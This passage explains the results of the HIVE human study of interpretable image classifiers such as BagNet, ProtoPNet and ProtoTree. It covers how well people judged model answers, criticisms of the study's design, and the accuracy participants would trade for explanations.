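People judged single answers better with BagNet and ProtoPNet than with Grad-CAM, but they did worse with all three interpretable models when choosing among four answers. On photographs of everyday objects, BagNet lost its advantage on single answers too. People accepted 66.0% of its right answers and 64.4% of its wrong ones, compared with 70.8% and 55.2% for Grad-CAM. HIVE therefore provides no consistent evidence that people judge answers better with interpretable models.

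One reason may be that people can find a step hard to judge even when it is simple to state. ProtoTree's similarity scores had almost no relation to people's ratings of how alike two patches looked (a correlation of 0.06), so a viewer may see no resemblance where ProtoTree finds a match. Confusion about decision trees was probably not the cause, since people correctly answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example.

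ProtoTree's size was another obstacle. It has 511 decision points, and people in trial runs found its full explanations overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues showed participants most of the path and asked them to make only the last two decisions. Colin and colleagues object that simplifying some methods makes the comparison unfair, because complexity is something a test should measure. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for hiding the models' activation values and splitting the prototypes by category, which is not how many of these models work. The poor results could therefore be partly due to how HIVE presented the models.

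Participants in HIVE still liked the idea of a model that explains itself. They said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as driving. A model that is 10.9 points less accurate gives 109 more wrong answers in every 1,000. Its explanations would have to help people correct that many extra mistakes to make up for the lost accuracy, but with every method in HIVE people accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Designers often try to show that interpretable models are about as accurate as ordinary ones, in which case users would not have to make this trade.
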